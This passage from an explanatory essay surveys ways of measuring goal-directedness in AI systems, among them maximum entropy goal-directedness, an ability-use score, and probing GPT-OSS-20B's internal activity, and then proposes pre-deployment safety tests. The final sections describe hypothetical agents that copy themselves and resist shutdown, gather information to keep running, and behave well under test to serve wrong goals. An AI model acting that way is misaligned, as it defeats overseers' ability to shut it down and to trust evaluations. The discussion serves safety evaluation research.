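where p_β(action) is proportional to exp(β × expected utility). MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness, and β says how consistently the model expects the system to pursue the goal. If cheese is worth 1 and no cheese −1, the best fit is β = ln 2, which predicts that the mouse will choose correctly 80% of the time. The average log probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always reached the cheese would score 0.69.

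In this example, MEG equals the mutual information between the position of the cheese and the mouse's choice. A mouse that ran away from the cheese 80% of the time would also score 0.19, but the fitted β would be negative. The sign of β therefore shows whether the mouse tends to run towards the cheese or away from it, which mutual information alone does not.

If the goal is unknown, a researcher can search a set of utility functions for the one that best predicts the behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in a simulated grid with a cliff. When they made the target area larger, the score for the true goal fell, because success became easier and so provided less evidence of a goal. The search still found a high score, but for a narrower goal that covered only the nearest target squares, which shows that the wrong goal can predict behaviour well.

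The measure does not exclude simple physical systems either. Suppose a marble starts on the left or right side of a bowl with equal probability and always rolls to the bottom. If a researcher treats the marble's direction as a decision, the marble scores 0.69, the same as the perfect mouse. Any deterministic system scores the maximum if the researcher allows goals about the system's own actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring a language model against the text it produces would not be very informative. A system's score can also change when it moves to new surroundings.

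Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, instead gave eight models a goal and measured how fully they used their abilities to achieve it:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result).

For example, a model scores two-thirds if it builds a tower 17 centimetres high when random choices would produce one of 15 and full use of its abilities would produce one of 18. The researchers estimated each model's abilities from separate subtasks. One task was to identify the two tallest of up to five simulated blocks from noisy measurements, then stack them. Most of the models, which dated from 2025 or earlier, took too few measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully. This method separates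 weak effort from weak ability, but it requires a known goal and a task that divides into measurable parts.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, also looked inside a model. They had GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open-weight model, navigate grids. When a key opened a door on the route, the model collected the key and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were toward the key.

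The researchers then trained small classifiers to read the model's internal activity, and recovered a rough map of where the agent and the goal were, along with plans for several moves. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this map, even where the map differed from the real grid. Reading a model's internal activity can therefore help distinguish a model that is wrong about where the goal is from one that is not pursuing it.

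### What a safety test would have to provide

A criterion useful for safety should identify a system's goal, measure how strongly the system pursues it, and give warning before deployment.

No physical account in the table identifies an AI system's goal without assuming it. Some assign every system the same goal, such as survival or open options, and the recent theories of intelligence take the goal as given from outside. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* instead proposes using interventions to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that store and stabilize information about a goal. This approach is closer to Arghal and colleagues' work than to any calculation of heat or survival.

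Semantic information only partly measures strength. It measures how much a system's survival depends on what the system knows, but not how hard it tries to survive. The agent in the illustration needs 2 bits a day to stay solvent whether it looks for better-paid work or just takes the jobs available. Everitt and colleagues' measure is better for assessing strength when the goal is known.

The conditions that Qu and colleagues set out are more practical as a warning. Before release, a developer could test in a sealed environment whether an agent can earn more than it spends and start new copies of itself. An agent that passed both tests might be hard to shut down, whatever its goal. The tests measure ability, though, and would miss an agent that does its damage in an hour and then stops.

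The two viability functions suggest another test. A developer could give an agent a task and all the money it needs, then watch whether it gathers information that would help it stay in operation but would not help with the task. Doing so repeatedly would be some evidence of an unassigned goal. Not finding such behaviour would be weaker evidence of safety because, as Arghal and colleagues point out, a system with the wrong goals may behave well in a test when that serves its purposes.
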